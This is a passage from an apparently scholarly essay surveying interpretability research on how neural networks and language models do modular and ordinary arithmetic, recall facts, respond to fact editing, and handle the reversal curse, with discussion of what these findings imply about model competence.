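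The second measurement, gradient symmetricity, compares the effects of slightly moving the point for *a* and the point for *b*. These effects should be the same in the Pizza, which uses only the sum of the two points, and should usually differ in the Clock, which multiplies them. The similarity was 99.37% for the Pizza network and 33.36% for the Clock network. The Pizza formula also fitted the Pizza network's scores better. With a single circle left in place, it accounted for about 99% of their variation, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula.

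To see what makes a network use one algorithm rather than the other, Zhong and colleagues varied the strength of attention. They replaced each attention pattern *M* with

*αM* + (1 − *α*)*J*,

where *J* gives every position equal weight and *α* runs from 0 to 1. At low values of *α* the networks mostly learned the Pizza, and at high values mostly the Clock. Wider networks switched at a higher *α*. Some networks may have used the Clock on some circles and the Pizza on others. Only about a third of the successful one-layer networks arranged the numbers on circles at all, and Zhong and colleagues did not work out how the rest add.

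### One algorithm or two?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the Clock and the Pizza are versions of one algorithm, which resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. By that theorem, a number's remainders modulo 7 and 13 determine its remainder modulo 91. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 with remainders 3 and 10. A neuron with a single frequency gives similar but less precise information, because it responds to a group of regularly spaced answers that includes the right one. A few frequencies together identify the right answer, and the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus.

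This argument is about the overall strategy. McCracken and colleagues accept that very different circuits can carry out the same strategy, just as two programs can perform the same search with different data structures.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), who include several members of the same team, make a stronger claim in *On the geometry and topology of representations*. They argue that the circuits are also essentially the same and that the pure Clock does not arise in practice. They downloaded one of Zhong and colleagues' Clock networks and examined the inputs to its MLP neurons at one frequency. These inputs should form a circle if attention had already added the angles, but they filled a disc, as midpoints do. In hundreds of other networks, with fixed or learned attention, most neurons also responded most strongly when *a* and *b* were close together on the circle.

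Some of Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues' other measurements suggest that the two kinds of network are not identical. The statistical distance between them, which is zero for identical distributions, was about 0.03 for the places where neurons respond most strongly, but 0.775 for gradient symmetricity. In networks with learned attention, they also found a few neurons that partly respond to *a* + *b* as a whole, which the Clock requires and a midpoint alone does not provide. These results fit a range of mixtures better than either one algorithm or two separate ones. Most of the computation starts from midpoints, and learned attention adds some of the multiplication that the Clock needs.

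An apparent difference between algorithms can also come from the method of analysis. Earlier studies of multiplication modulo a prime found a mixture of all frequencies, which suggested a different algorithm from the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traces the mixture to those studies' choice of frequencies, which suited addition but not multiplication. Every nonzero number modulo a prime is a power of some base number, and multiplying powers adds their exponents. Modulo 7, for example, 6 is 3³ and 4 is 3⁴, so their product is 3⁷, which equals 3. The paper's analysis in terms of these exponents found only a few frequencies and showed that the network multiplies by adding exponents on a clock.

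Networks that use the same algorithm can still differ in their details. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes how frequencies compete within each neuron during training and how the neuron's random starting values determine which one dominates.

### A dispute about shuffling cards

In another dispute, two teams studied the same kind of network on the same task and described its algorithm differently. There are 120 ways to shuffle five cards, and one shuffle followed by a second always has the same effect as some single shuffle. The network had to identify that single shuffle. Mathematicians call a system of this kind a group, and the numbers on a clock face also form one.

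Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the network uses representation theory, which treats the members of a group as matrices. Each shuffle *a* gets a matrix *ρ*(*a*), and multiplying matrices matches combining shuffles, so that *ρ*(*a*)*ρ*(*b*) = *ρ*(*ab*). The score for a possible answer *c* is

tr(*ρ*(*a*)*ρ*(*b*)*ρ*(*c*⁻¹)),

where *c*⁻¹ is the shuffle that undoes *c* and tr adds up the numbers on the matrix's diagonal. If *c* is right, the product is the matrix that changes nothing, which gives the highest possible score. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the score is 2 cos *w*(*a* + *b* − *c*), so the Clock is a special case. Chughtai and colleagues found that the scores predicted by just two kinds of matrix accounted for 84.8% of the variation in the network's scores.

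Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, recreated the experiment and found no evidence that the network multiplies matrices, apart from one trivial case with single numbers. They concluded that it uses cosets, which are sets of related shuffles, such as all those that move card 1 to place 5. Two shuffles in a row move card 1 to place 5 only if the place where the first puts card 1 is the place from which the second moves a card to place 5. A neuron can test whether these places match by assigning the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 to the five places for one shuffle and the opposite values for the other. The two values add up to zero only when the places match. Twenty-five such tests, one for each combination of card and place, are enough to identify any shuffle.

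Each neuron outputs zero for negative sums, so it misses some of the mismatches. If the coset account is right, the network should do better when its neurons output the absolute value of the sum. Stander and colleagues made this change in 128 networks, and the average loss fell almost to zero. As the coset account also predicted, reversing the signs of the values for one shuffle reduced accuracy to zero, while reversing them for both had no effect. Stander and colleagues also showed that neurons tuned to cosets would produce most of the patterns that Chughtai and colleagues had taken as evidence for the matrix account. The coset account is better supported because it also predicted results that the matrix account did not.

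Wu, Jaburi and colleagues tried to reconcile the two accounts in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024). They found that the networks had learned small sets of vectors, and that the matrices Chughtai and colleagues had described rearrange the vectors within each set. To test their explanation, they used it to prove a minimum accuracy for each network without trying every pair of shuffles. For 45% of the networks trained on five cards, they proved an accuracy of at least 95%. They could not get a useful guarantee from either earlier explanation alone. This suggests both were incomplete, but the new explanation may also be incomplete for the networks without a strong guarantee.

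### Can all of these networks add?

The Clock and Pizza networks get every possible sum right, and each learned a method that also works for pairs outside its training data. Millière and Rathkopf's standard is whether a method is general, so by that standard both kinds of network can add modulo *p*. Both also have what Beckmann and Queloz call "principled understanding", which a model has when it stops relying on memorised facts and learns a compact circuit that connects them. Both judgements hold whether the Clock and the Pizza are one algorithm or two.

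These results also don't show that the networks could add three numbers or use a different modulus, because they accept only two numbers at a time and have only one modulus. Some larger models are more flexible. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) found that the language model Llama-3.1-8B uses the same addition mechanism for hours, days and months.

The dispute does affect more specific claims, such as "it adds angles" or "it multiplies the coordinates". If Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues are right, Zhong and colleagues' Clock network does not add angles in its attention layer, but this would not change the judgement that it can add. Such details matter for predicting what happens when part of a network stops working. With only one circle left, the Pizza network failed on numbers nearly opposite each other, while the Clock network's accuracy did not depend on the difference between the numbers.

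A network that has only memorised its training pairs is a different case, because it fails on new ones. After about 1,400 passes, Nanda and colleagues' network got all its training pairs right, and someone who tested it only on those would have wrongly concluded that it could add. Testing it on new pairs is enough to correct that conclusion, without any internal analysis. If the training data had included all 12,769 pairs, there would have been no new pairs to test, and researchers would have had to look inside the network to tell whether it was adding or retrieving answers from something like a lookup table.

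The network's later failures are harder to interpret. Nanda and colleagues went back through its training and removed the five frequencies that the finished network uses. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, this increasingly damaged its answers on the training pairs, although its performance on new pairs remained poor. The network was therefore already building the circuit for addition while it still relied on memorised answers. After that, weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, removed most of the memorised part, and accuracy on new pairs rose sharply.

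Just before this rise, the network would have failed a behavioural test of addition, even though it already contained much of the circuit it would later use to add. Failing the test was therefore weak evidence that the network had no ability to add. But the partial circuit doesn't show that the network could already add, because the circuit kept improving as the memorised answers disappeared. Nanda and colleagues also needed to know which frequencies the finished network would use to detect the circuit earlier in training.

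## Do language models that add correctly know how to add?

The networks in the previous section did only modular arithmetic and similar tasks. Large language models pick up arithmetic while learning to predict text, and even fairly small ones get most short sums right. Llama-3-8B, which has 8 billion weights, correctly adds two numbers between 0 and 300 about 97% of the time. It might do this by recalling sums from its training text, by following a general method, or by something in between.

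### Rules in single neurons

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2025) searched Llama-3-8B for its arithmetic circuit and repeated the analysis on three other models. They used short prompts such as "226 − 68 =". Llama-3-8B has a single token for every whole number below 1,000, so it has to produce the whole answer in one step.

They replaced the output of one attention head or MLP layer with its output for a different problem, such as "21 + 17 =". If *r* is the answer to the first problem (158) and *r*′ the answer to the second (38), they measured the effect of the swap as

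½ × [(P₁(*r*′) − P₀(*r*′)) / P₀(*r*′) + (P₀(*r*) − P₁(*r*)) / P₁(*r*)],

where P₀ gives the model's probabilities before the swap and P₁ those after it. A large effect means that the component matters, because the swap made 38 more likely or 158 less likely.

Only a few attention heads had a large effect. They copy the two numbers and the operation sign to the last position, where MLP layers in the upper half of the model compute the answer. When the researchers replaced everything outside this circuit with average activations, the circuit kept 96% of the model's performance on their measure. About 200 neurons in each upper MLP layer, or 1.5%, were enough.

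Nikankin and colleagues then plotted how strongly each of these neurons responded to every pair of numbers. Many respond to a simple pattern. Some fire when one of the numbers or the answer falls in a certain range, and others when it leaves a certain remainder when divided by some number, for example when the answer is a multiple of 8. Others respond to particular digits, for example when the second number ends in 8. A few have narrower roles, such as a subtraction neuron that fires when the two numbers are equal and raises the score of the answer 0.

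Of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation, 91% matched at least one pattern. The criterion was fairly loose, since a neuron matched if the pattern predicted 60% of the problems that activated it most. The researchers also drew up the list of patterns themselves after looking at the plots.

The subtraction 226 − 68 shows how such rules can combine. One neuron responds because dividing 68 by 50 leaves a remainder of 18, which is within the neuron's range of 5 to 25. It depends on only one of the numbers, so it can't favour the right answer by itself, but later layers can use its output. A second neuron raises the scores of all answers from 150 to 180, and a third raises the scores of answers ending in 8. Together, these two leave 158, 168 and 178 tied. The table adds an imagined neuron for answers from 130 to 160, with each rule assumed to be worth one point.

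| Possible answer | From 150 to 180 | Ends in 8 | From 130 to 160 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 148 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 157 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 158 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 168 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

In the real model, many more neurons contribute, and by different amounts. Nikankin and colleagues call the result a bag of heuristics, which is also how Lin's group described Othello-GPT.

If these rules produce the answers, switching one off should mainly harm the problems it applies to. The model had originally solved every addition problem, but with a rule switched off, its accuracy fell to an average of 56% on the problems the rule applied to and 86% on the others. The researchers also switched off neurons whose rules fit each individual problem, which did far more damage than switching off the same number of neurons whose rules did not fit. In Pythia-6.9B, another of the four models, switching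 off 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero.

### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, began with how models represent numbers. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B on sums of two numbers below 100. In their account, the activations for a number *a* depend mostly on nine quantities: *a* itself, and

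cos(2π*a*/*T*) and sin(2π*a*/*T*) for *T* = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

For each value of *T*, the numbers go round a circle once every *T* steps. On the circle for *T* = 10, the numbers 7, 17 and 27 are at the same point, so position gives the last digit. Adding the straight line for *a* stretches a circle into a helix.

To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave it a sum with the wrong first number and inserted a representation of the right one. Inserting the model's own activations for the right number raised the score of the right answer by 8.34 at the best layer. A reconstruction from the nine helix quantities raised it by 7.21, a general statistical summary of the same size by 6.13, and a polynomial by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect.

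Kantamneni and Tegmark also found a helix for the sum at the last position, and concluded that the models add by rotation, like the Clock networks. In GPT-J, MLP layers 14 to 18 build this helix and later layers turn it into an answer. But they could not isolate the step that combines the two rotations, so the evidence for the helix is stronger than the evidence that the models add by rotation. The helix for the sum also had less effect in Llama-3.1-8B, which they suspect uses other methods as well.

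Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, retested the geometry in the same three models, but only at the last position. Whenever the evidence strongly favoured one shape, it was either a helix whose radius changes with the number or a combination of two circles, which refines the original account. They then removed information about related quantities from the activations. In 81% of 1,330 cases, this did not strengthen the evidence for the shape, so they concluded that the shape belonged to a related quantity. For example, a shape that seems to represent the last digit of a product may instead represent the product of the last digits.

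Their rule is strict, because it counts a shape as borrowed even if the evidence for it stays the same. Borrowed shapes also affected the output about as often as the others. The result is therefore more a reason to be cautious about what a particular shape represents than about whether the model uses it.

### Two paths to 95

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic used circuit tracing to find out how the company's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They found features working along parallel paths. One path estimates the size of the answer, where features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 lead to one for a sum near 92. Another uses something like a lookup table for single digits to work out the last digit, where features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 lead to one for a sum ending in 5. The model combines these results to get 95.

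A rough size and a last digit can be enough for an exact answer. Numbers with the same last digit are 10 apart. If *e* is the estimate and *s* is the true sum, *s* is therefore the closest number to *e* with the right last digit whenever

|*e* − *s*| < 5.

Here 95 is 3 away from the estimate of 92, while 85 is 7 away. This method needs no carrying. If the estimate is off by more than 5, the answer will be wrong by a multiple of 10.

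Interventions supported the view that the paths are separate. When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98, which has the right size but the last digit of 9 + 9. The match was not perfect, since suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91, although 6 + 6 would end in 2.

The feature that combines 6 and 9 was also active in text that contained no written sum, such as a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, whose volume numbers start at 1 in 1960. The model predicted 1995 as the citation's year. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 + 9, the prediction changed to 1998. A memorised answer to "36 + 59" could not explain this change.

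### Do the three accounts conflict?

The accounts mostly describe different levels of the same process. The helix describes how a model represents numbers, the heuristics describe what individual neurons respond to, and the trace describes how groups of features influence one another. A neuron that responds to answers ending in 8 could get its information from the helix's circle with period 10, and one that responds to a range of answers could use the line and the circle with period 100. When Kantamneni and Tegmark modelled the inputs to GPT-J's most important neurons as sums of waves with the helix's periods, the neurons kept about 75% of their performance.

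*Modular Arithmetic* (2025) suggests that a neuron that responds to answers with a certain remainder after division by 5 may be part of a circuit for the last digit, and that a range neuron may be part of a circuit for the higher digits. The evidence comes from a small sample of neurons.

Researchers still disagree about whether the models use a single algorithm to add. Kantamneni and Tegmark think they do, by manipulating helices, while Nikankin and colleagues think periodic features are only part of a looser collection of rules. Some features in Claude 3.5 Haiku support the second view, because they respond to numbers that begin with particular digits, a pattern that waves do not describe well. Settling the question for GPT-J would require finding the step that combines the two numbers.

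The answer may also differ between models. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) found periodic representations of numbers across many language models. But in models trained only on addition, how the tokenizer split numbers determined whether these representations appeared.

### Symbols, word problems and code

A person who can multiply should be able to whether the problem is written in symbols or as a story. Llama-3-8B answered 75.4% of 2,520 multiplications correctly when they were written in symbols, 96.9% when the same problems were written as Python code and 65.3% when they were word problems. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) asked in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* whether the model uses different neurons for each form.

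The researchers identified the most important neurons for each of the three formats separately and found a core that all three shared. Removing this core quickly destroyed performance, while removing the same number of random neurons had little effect. For addition and subtraction, a few hundred shared neurons per layer were almost enough to restore full performance when the researchers replaced the other neurons in the upper layers with averages and left attention and the lower layers intact.

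Naganna and colleagues also took problems that the model solved in one format but not in another, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. Copying the activations of about 50 neurons per layer corrected more than 97% of failures in addition and subtraction and 80% to 85% in multiplication. They conclude that the failures come from different activity in the same circuit.

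The transfer is less informative than these percentages suggest, because the neurons are in the upper half of the model, where the activations from a successful run may already contain the answer. Copying them could supply the answer without repairing the calculation. The result does show that the formats share a late stage, so a failure on a word problem is weak evidence that the model cannot do the arithmetic. The model may have made its mistake earlier, such as when extracting the numbers from the story.

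The neurons' roles varied more across formats than their importance did. On average, only 30.6% of the shared neurons matched exactly the same families of rules in all three formats, although partial overlap was common.

### Do the errors fall where the mechanisms predict?

Some models write numbers one digit at a time, starting from the left, which is a problem because carries move from right to left. In 147 + 255, the units add up to 12 and send a carry to the tens. The tens then add up to 10 and send another carry to the hundreds. The model needs both carries before it can write the 4 in 402.

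In *The Lookahead Limitation*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025) proposed that such models look only one digit ahead. If the tens digits add up to 8 or less, there is no carry into the hundreds, and if they add up to 10 or more, there always is. If they add up to 9, the carry depends on the units, so a model that looks only at the tens has to guess.

Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B were tested on five sets of 100 sums. They usually got the first digit right in the three sets where looking one digit ahead is enough, but struggled in the two sets where the tens digits added up to 9, whether or not a carry came from the units. Internal evidence also suggested that the models look only one digit ahead. When they were about to write the first digit, probes could read the answer's last digit with less than 24% accuracy.

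Baeumel and colleagues also calculated that the heuristic should get the first digit right 97.4% of the time, close to the 94.6% to 98.0% they measured. Their calculation treats all 19 possible sums of two digits as equally common. But 10 of the 100 pairs of digits add to 9, so the prediction for random digits should be about 95%. The pattern across the five sets is therefore better evidence than the match in overall accuracy.

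GPT-J makes a different kind of error, usually missing by exactly 10. In Kantamneni and Tegmark's tests, 45.7% of its wrong numbers were 10 too low and 27.9% were 10 too high. Answers that were 10 too low were no more common when the last digits required a carry, which suggests that forgetting to carry was not the cause. Kantamneni and Tegmark attribute the errors to the final stage, where numbers 10 away from the right answer also receive high scores. One would also expect errors of exactly 10 from a method that gets the last digit right but misjudges the size of the answer.

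For Llama-3-8B, the list of rules does not predict which problems the model will get wrong. Nikankin and colleagues thought too few rules might apply to those problems, but on average more applied to them than to the problems the model solved. However, the matching neurons together gave slightly less support to the right answer on the problems the model got wrong.

### The model's own account

After Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 95, the Anthropic researchers asked how it got that answer. It replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. This is the method taught in school, but it doesn't match the paths in the trace. The researchers traced the sum again in this conversation and found the same kinds of features.

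The model probably learned to explain addition from explanations people wrote, while training shaped its addition circuits separately. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) points out that a model produces its explanation in a further computation, which need not use whatever produced the answer. Still, in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), such explanations improved other models' predictions of a model's behaviour by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points.

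The mismatch is evidence that the model doesn't know how it adds, but not that it can't add. People can also be wrong about their own methods. In *The influence of home environmental factors on kindergarten children's addition strategy use*, some children might say they just knew an answer after an experimenter had seen them counting on their fingers. The researchers then recorded counting as the strategy, and did not conclude that the child had failed to add.

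### Heuristics and competence

People also add with a mixture of memorised facts and shortcuts. *When is working memory important for arithmetic?* gives three ways to solve 5 + 7: remembering the answer, counting on from 5, or adding 5 to reach 10 and then adding 2. According to *Decade effects in mental addition*, even adults often break sums into easier steps, especially with larger numbers. Adults have little reason to memorise sums beyond single digits, and Claude 3.5 Haiku's table for last digits is similarly limited. Most adults can add even though they rely on such a mixture, so relying on one does not rule out competence.

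The heuristics are also much more general than a list of memorised sums. A table of 100 single-digit additions gives the last digit of all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, and combining that digit with a good enough estimate of the sum gives the full answer. By Millière and Rathkopf's standard of generality, this supports crediting the models with an ability to do short sums, even though their methods are called heuristics.

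But an adult who is unsure of a shortcut can add column by column on paper, which works for numbers of any length. None of these studies found such a method in the circuits. The heuristics therefore weaken the inference from correct short sums to a general procedure for addition, and they support a narrower claim about what the models can do.

How narrowly to describe the ability depends on the model. GPT-J got 80.5% of sums right when both numbers were below 100 and the prompt told it to output only a number. It got 23% right in Nikankin and colleagues' tests, which used numbers up to 300 and no instructions. Kantamneni and Tegmark also found that GPT-J represents three-digit numbers differently from smaller ones. "GPT-J can add" is therefore too broad a claim, while "Llama-3-8B can usually add two numbers up to 300" is well supported.

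All of this evidence comes from short problems that small or mid-sized models answer in one step. A model that writes out its working can write down a carry and use it in the next step, so the limits of a single step may not apply. The findings also don't show limits on the reasoning systems that proved major open conjectures in mathematics in 2026. Such a system might still add 36 and 59 by combining a rough estimate of the sum with its last digit, but that would be no reason to doubt its proofs, because mathematicians and proof-checking programs can examine them directly.

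## Does a language model that states a fact know it?

If a network only retrieves stored sums, that is a reason to deny that it can add, but retrieval is no reason to deny that it knows where the Eiffel Tower is, because nobody can calculate a tower's location. A model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" must have learned some link between the two in training. It may have memorised a string of words, or it may have learned an association that it can use in other ways.

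### From the subject to the answer

*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) traced how two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, complete such sentences. The study used about 1,200 prompts per model, all of which the model completed correctly, and found a three-step process.

For the Eiffel Tower, the model's early layers would build up a description of the subject at its last token, "Tower". Each token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens, so this is the first position where the whole name is available. MLP layers there would add associated information, such as France, iron and Paris. Information from the words "is in" would then reach the final position, where the model has to produce a location, and attention heads at that position would extract "Paris" from the description of the tower.

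To examine the description, Geva and colleagues converted the activations at the subject's last token into scores for every token in the vocabulary. For "Iron Man", high-scoring tokens included "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark". In the upper layers, close to half of the top 50 tokens came from Wikipedia passages about the subject. Switching off ten consecutive early MLP layers at this position reduced that share by about 88%, while switching off attention there reduced it by less than 30%.

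The order of the other steps was established by blocking attention from the final position, several layers at a time. Blocking attention to the subject lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words lowered it by 35% to 45%, and this effect came in earlier layers. The final position therefore receives the relation before the information about the subject.

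In 68.2% of GPT-2's completions, the contribution of at least one attention layer promoted the answer more than any other token. The answer was only about the thousandth most prominent token in the description of the subject, so attention was selecting it rather than copying the most prominent token. This is the usual route to an answer, but MLP layers also extracted the answer in 31.3% of completions, sometimes when no attention layer had done so.

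### Editing a fact

A year earlier, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, had tried to find out where a model stores its facts. Their method, causal tracing, runs the same prompt three times. The first run is normal. In the second, random noise on the subject's tokens makes the model lose the answer. The third run keeps the noise but restores the original activations *h* at one position in one layer. The effect of *h* is then

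P(answer with noise and *h* restored) − P(answer with noise).

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the answer's probability in GPT-2 XL by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the activations at the subject's last token in the 15th layer recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring the contributions of MLP layers at this token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

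Meng and colleagues concluded that MLP layers in the middle of the model store facts, and tested this by rewriting some. They treated a weight matrix *W* in one of these layers as a memory. Given a vector *k* that stands for the subject, it returns a vector *Wk* with information about that subject. To move the Space Needle from Seattle to Paris, they searched for a vector *v* that makes the model answer "Paris" and changed the matrix to

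*W*′ = *W* + (*v* − *Wk*)*u*ᵀ, with *u*ᵀ*k* = 1.

Multiplying both sides by *k* gives *W*′*k* = *v*, so the memory now returns the new information for the Space Needle. Here *u* is chosen to disturb the layer's other memories as little as possible.

They tested the method on 7,500 false statements. After the edit, the model gave the false answer a higher probability than the true one in nearly every case, and in 96.4% of cases when the prompt was reworded. For similar subjects where the old answer was correct, the model preferred that answer in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before the edit. Ordinary fine-tuning reduced this to 40.4%.

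The edits also affected text that did not repeat the new statement. After Meng and colleagues changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, the model wrote that he was known for inventing the first vaccine. A memorised sentence could not explain why one change to the weights affects so many different continuations, so the experiment is good evidence that the model has an association with Curie that it uses in many contexts.

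A successful edit is weaker evidence about where the model stores a fact. Peter Hase and three co-authors showed in 2023 that editing weights in other places can also change a fact, and that the place where causal tracing seems to find it does not predict where editing works best. A successful edit shows that a layer can supply the new answer, but the model may have stored the old one elsewhere. Geva and colleagues also found signs that storage is more widespread. In 30.2% of the cases in which GPT-2's attention extracted an answer, the weights of an attention head linked the subject directly to the answer.

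These findings undercut the claim that facts are stored in particular middle layers, but not the claim that the model recalls them. Meng and colleagues reported that their edits work in only one direction, which is a more important limit on the claim about recall. Changing the model's output about the Space Needle does not change its answer when it is asked for Seattle's iconic landmark, which takes a second edit.

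### Facts that work in only one direction

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, found the same one-sidedness in behaviour. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". The name always came first in 30 of the facts, and the description always came first in another 30. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings. The training data also included other facts in both orders, so that the model could learn that such statements are reversible. The table shows how often the largest version of GPT-3 then gave the right answer.

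| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

When Berglund and colleagues gave the model a description, the correct name was no more probable than a random name from the training data. Larger models did no better than smaller ones.

They also asked GPT-4 about real people. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, which gave 1,573 pairs of parent and child. When they asked for each parent's child, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time, even though they counted one right answer in ten tries as a success. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother, but could not name her son.

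This comparison is harder to interpret than the one with invented facts. GPT-4's training text probably mentions most of these parents only after their famous children, but nobody outside OpenAI can check. OpenAI may also have trained the model to avoid giving information about private individuals. Such training cannot fully explain the result, because Llama-1 models without it also did much better at naming the parent than the child.

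When Berglund and colleagues put a fact in GPT-3's prompt and asked for it in the other direction, three of the model's four sizes were right every time, and the smallest was right at least 96.67% of the time. The failure to reverse facts therefore concerns facts that a model has to recall from its weights.

### A one-way association

Behavioural tests established the reversal curse, and research on the inside of models suggested an explanation. When a model trains on "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer", it has to predict her name from his. Berglund and colleagues suggest that this changes the model's representation of Tom Cruise to include information about his mother. The model doesn't have to predict his name from hers in this step, so its representation of her need not change to include information about him.

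This fits the three steps that Geva and colleagues found. When asked about Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son, a model would build a description of her from whatever it had learned to associate with her name. If that description does not include "Tom Cruise", attention cannot extract his name from it. But Berglund and colleagues did not look inside their own models, and they call the earlier internal studies circumstantial evidence.

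Another possible explanation is that the models have not learned how a relation and its inverse are connected. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, separated the two explanations by training small models from scratch on invented families. For some families, the training text included "A is the father of B" but never said that B is the son of A. The models could still answer "Who is the son of A?" more than 95% of the time under the best training conditions. This question requires the inverse relation but keeps the names in the same order as the training text. Accuracy dropped sharply when the questions reversed that order. Diffusion language models, which do not generate text from left to right, did not show this drop. The reversal failures in these models therefore came mainly from the order of the names rather than from an inability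 to infer the inverse relation.

### What it takes to remove the curse

Early remedies added training text in the missing direction. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) had already attributed the problem partly to the training objective, next-token prediction.

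In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried a more surprising remedy. They added statements to the training data that seem to contain no information, such as "The name of Bob is Bob". They proved that this can work in a one-layer transformer. A simplified version of their argument, for a couple called Alice and Bob, needs only four numbers, which measure how strongly each name leads to itself and to the other.

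| | Leads to Alice | Leads to Bob |
|---|---|---|
| From Alice | 1 | 1 |
| From Bob | *x* | 1 |

Training on "Alice's husband is Bob" sets only the number that leads from Alice to Bob. The other three can stay at zero, including *x*, which the model needs to get from Bob back to Alice. The statements about identity also set the two numbers that lead from each name to itself. In this kind of model, training favours weights with a small nuclear norm, a measure of how much independent structure a table of numbers has. For *x* up to 1, the square of the norm is

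4 + (1 − *x*)²,

which is smallest when *x* = 1. The model thus acquires the reverse association because it makes the whole table simpler.

In a real language model with a billion weights, the remedy raised accuracy on reversed questions from almost zero to about 50%. It worked only when Ma and colleagues worded part of the data as "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice", and the model also learned a bad shortcut, answering that Bob's wife is Bob. Accuracy was nearly 100% for one-token names but only 10% for three-token names. The result is evidence against the view that models trained to predict the next token can never reverse a fact unless their training data also states it in reverse.

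Training a model to answer reversed questions does not necessarily give it a single representation of the fact. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) trained models to fill in blanks anywhere in a statement, using either BERT's method or a modified form of next-token prediction. On reversed questions about the invented celebrities, accuracy was 86.4% with BERT's method and 45.0% with the other. It fell to zero when the researchers never blanked out the name that the reversed question asks for, so the models evidently had to be trained to predict that name.

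Coda-Forno and colleagues then compared the models' activations when answering each question and its reverse. If a model had one representation of the fact, these activations should be similar, but they were far apart. A fact and its reverse might also be connected by a consistent shift, as "king" and "queen" are in some models of word meaning. The researchers trained probes to recognise such a shift. In the models with modified next-token prediction, the probes could not distinguish it from the difference between two unrelated facts. In the BERT-type models, the probes mostly confused it with the difference between two facts about the same subject.

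The two directions therefore look like separate entries in memory. The evidence is limited, because linear probes would miss a more complicated connection and there were no interventions. If the entries are separate, changing one should leave the other unchanged, which an editing experiment could test.

Storing the fact as separate entries would also not be a good reason to deny that such a model knows it. The models had read each test fact in only one order, but they could answer many of them in both. The judgement that a model knows a fact should rest on its ability to use the fact in either order after learning it in one, however it stores the fact.

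### How current models do

The reversal curse is much milder in recent models, at least for facts on Wikipedia. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, on 2,150 such facts. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could produce it when given the passage that originally led up to it. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts.

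The researchers then asked about the encoded facts without the passage. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of them when the question followed the order of the source and 74% when it reversed the order. When the model could think before answering, the gap shrank from 9 percentage points to 2. These figures probably understate the effect of question order for facts that appear in only one order in a model's training data, since much of what is on Wikipedia also appears elsewhere in other words.

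Calderon and colleagues found no such gap in multiple-choice questions. Reversed questions were easier than direct ones for nine models and about equally hard for the other four. They conclude that the models have the association in both directions and only have trouble recalling it.

The multiple-choice result does not establish this, because the answer options include the name the model would otherwise have to find. Suppose the question is which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, and one option is Oasis. A model that can get from "Oasis" to the Boardwalk, but not from the Boardwalk to "Oasis", could start from that option, recall the club and match it to the question. Thinking could help in the same way, by letting the model propose several bands and check each one. Calderon and colleagues' explanation is that thinking makes encoded facts easier to find. Both explanations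 fit their results, and telling them apart would require looking inside the models or at what they write while thinking.

### Combining two facts

A model that knows two facts should also be able to combine them. The Anthropic researchers who traced addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku also traced how it names the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which helped produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The model was therefore using the state to find the capital, although the trace also contained a more direct path from Dallas to Austin.

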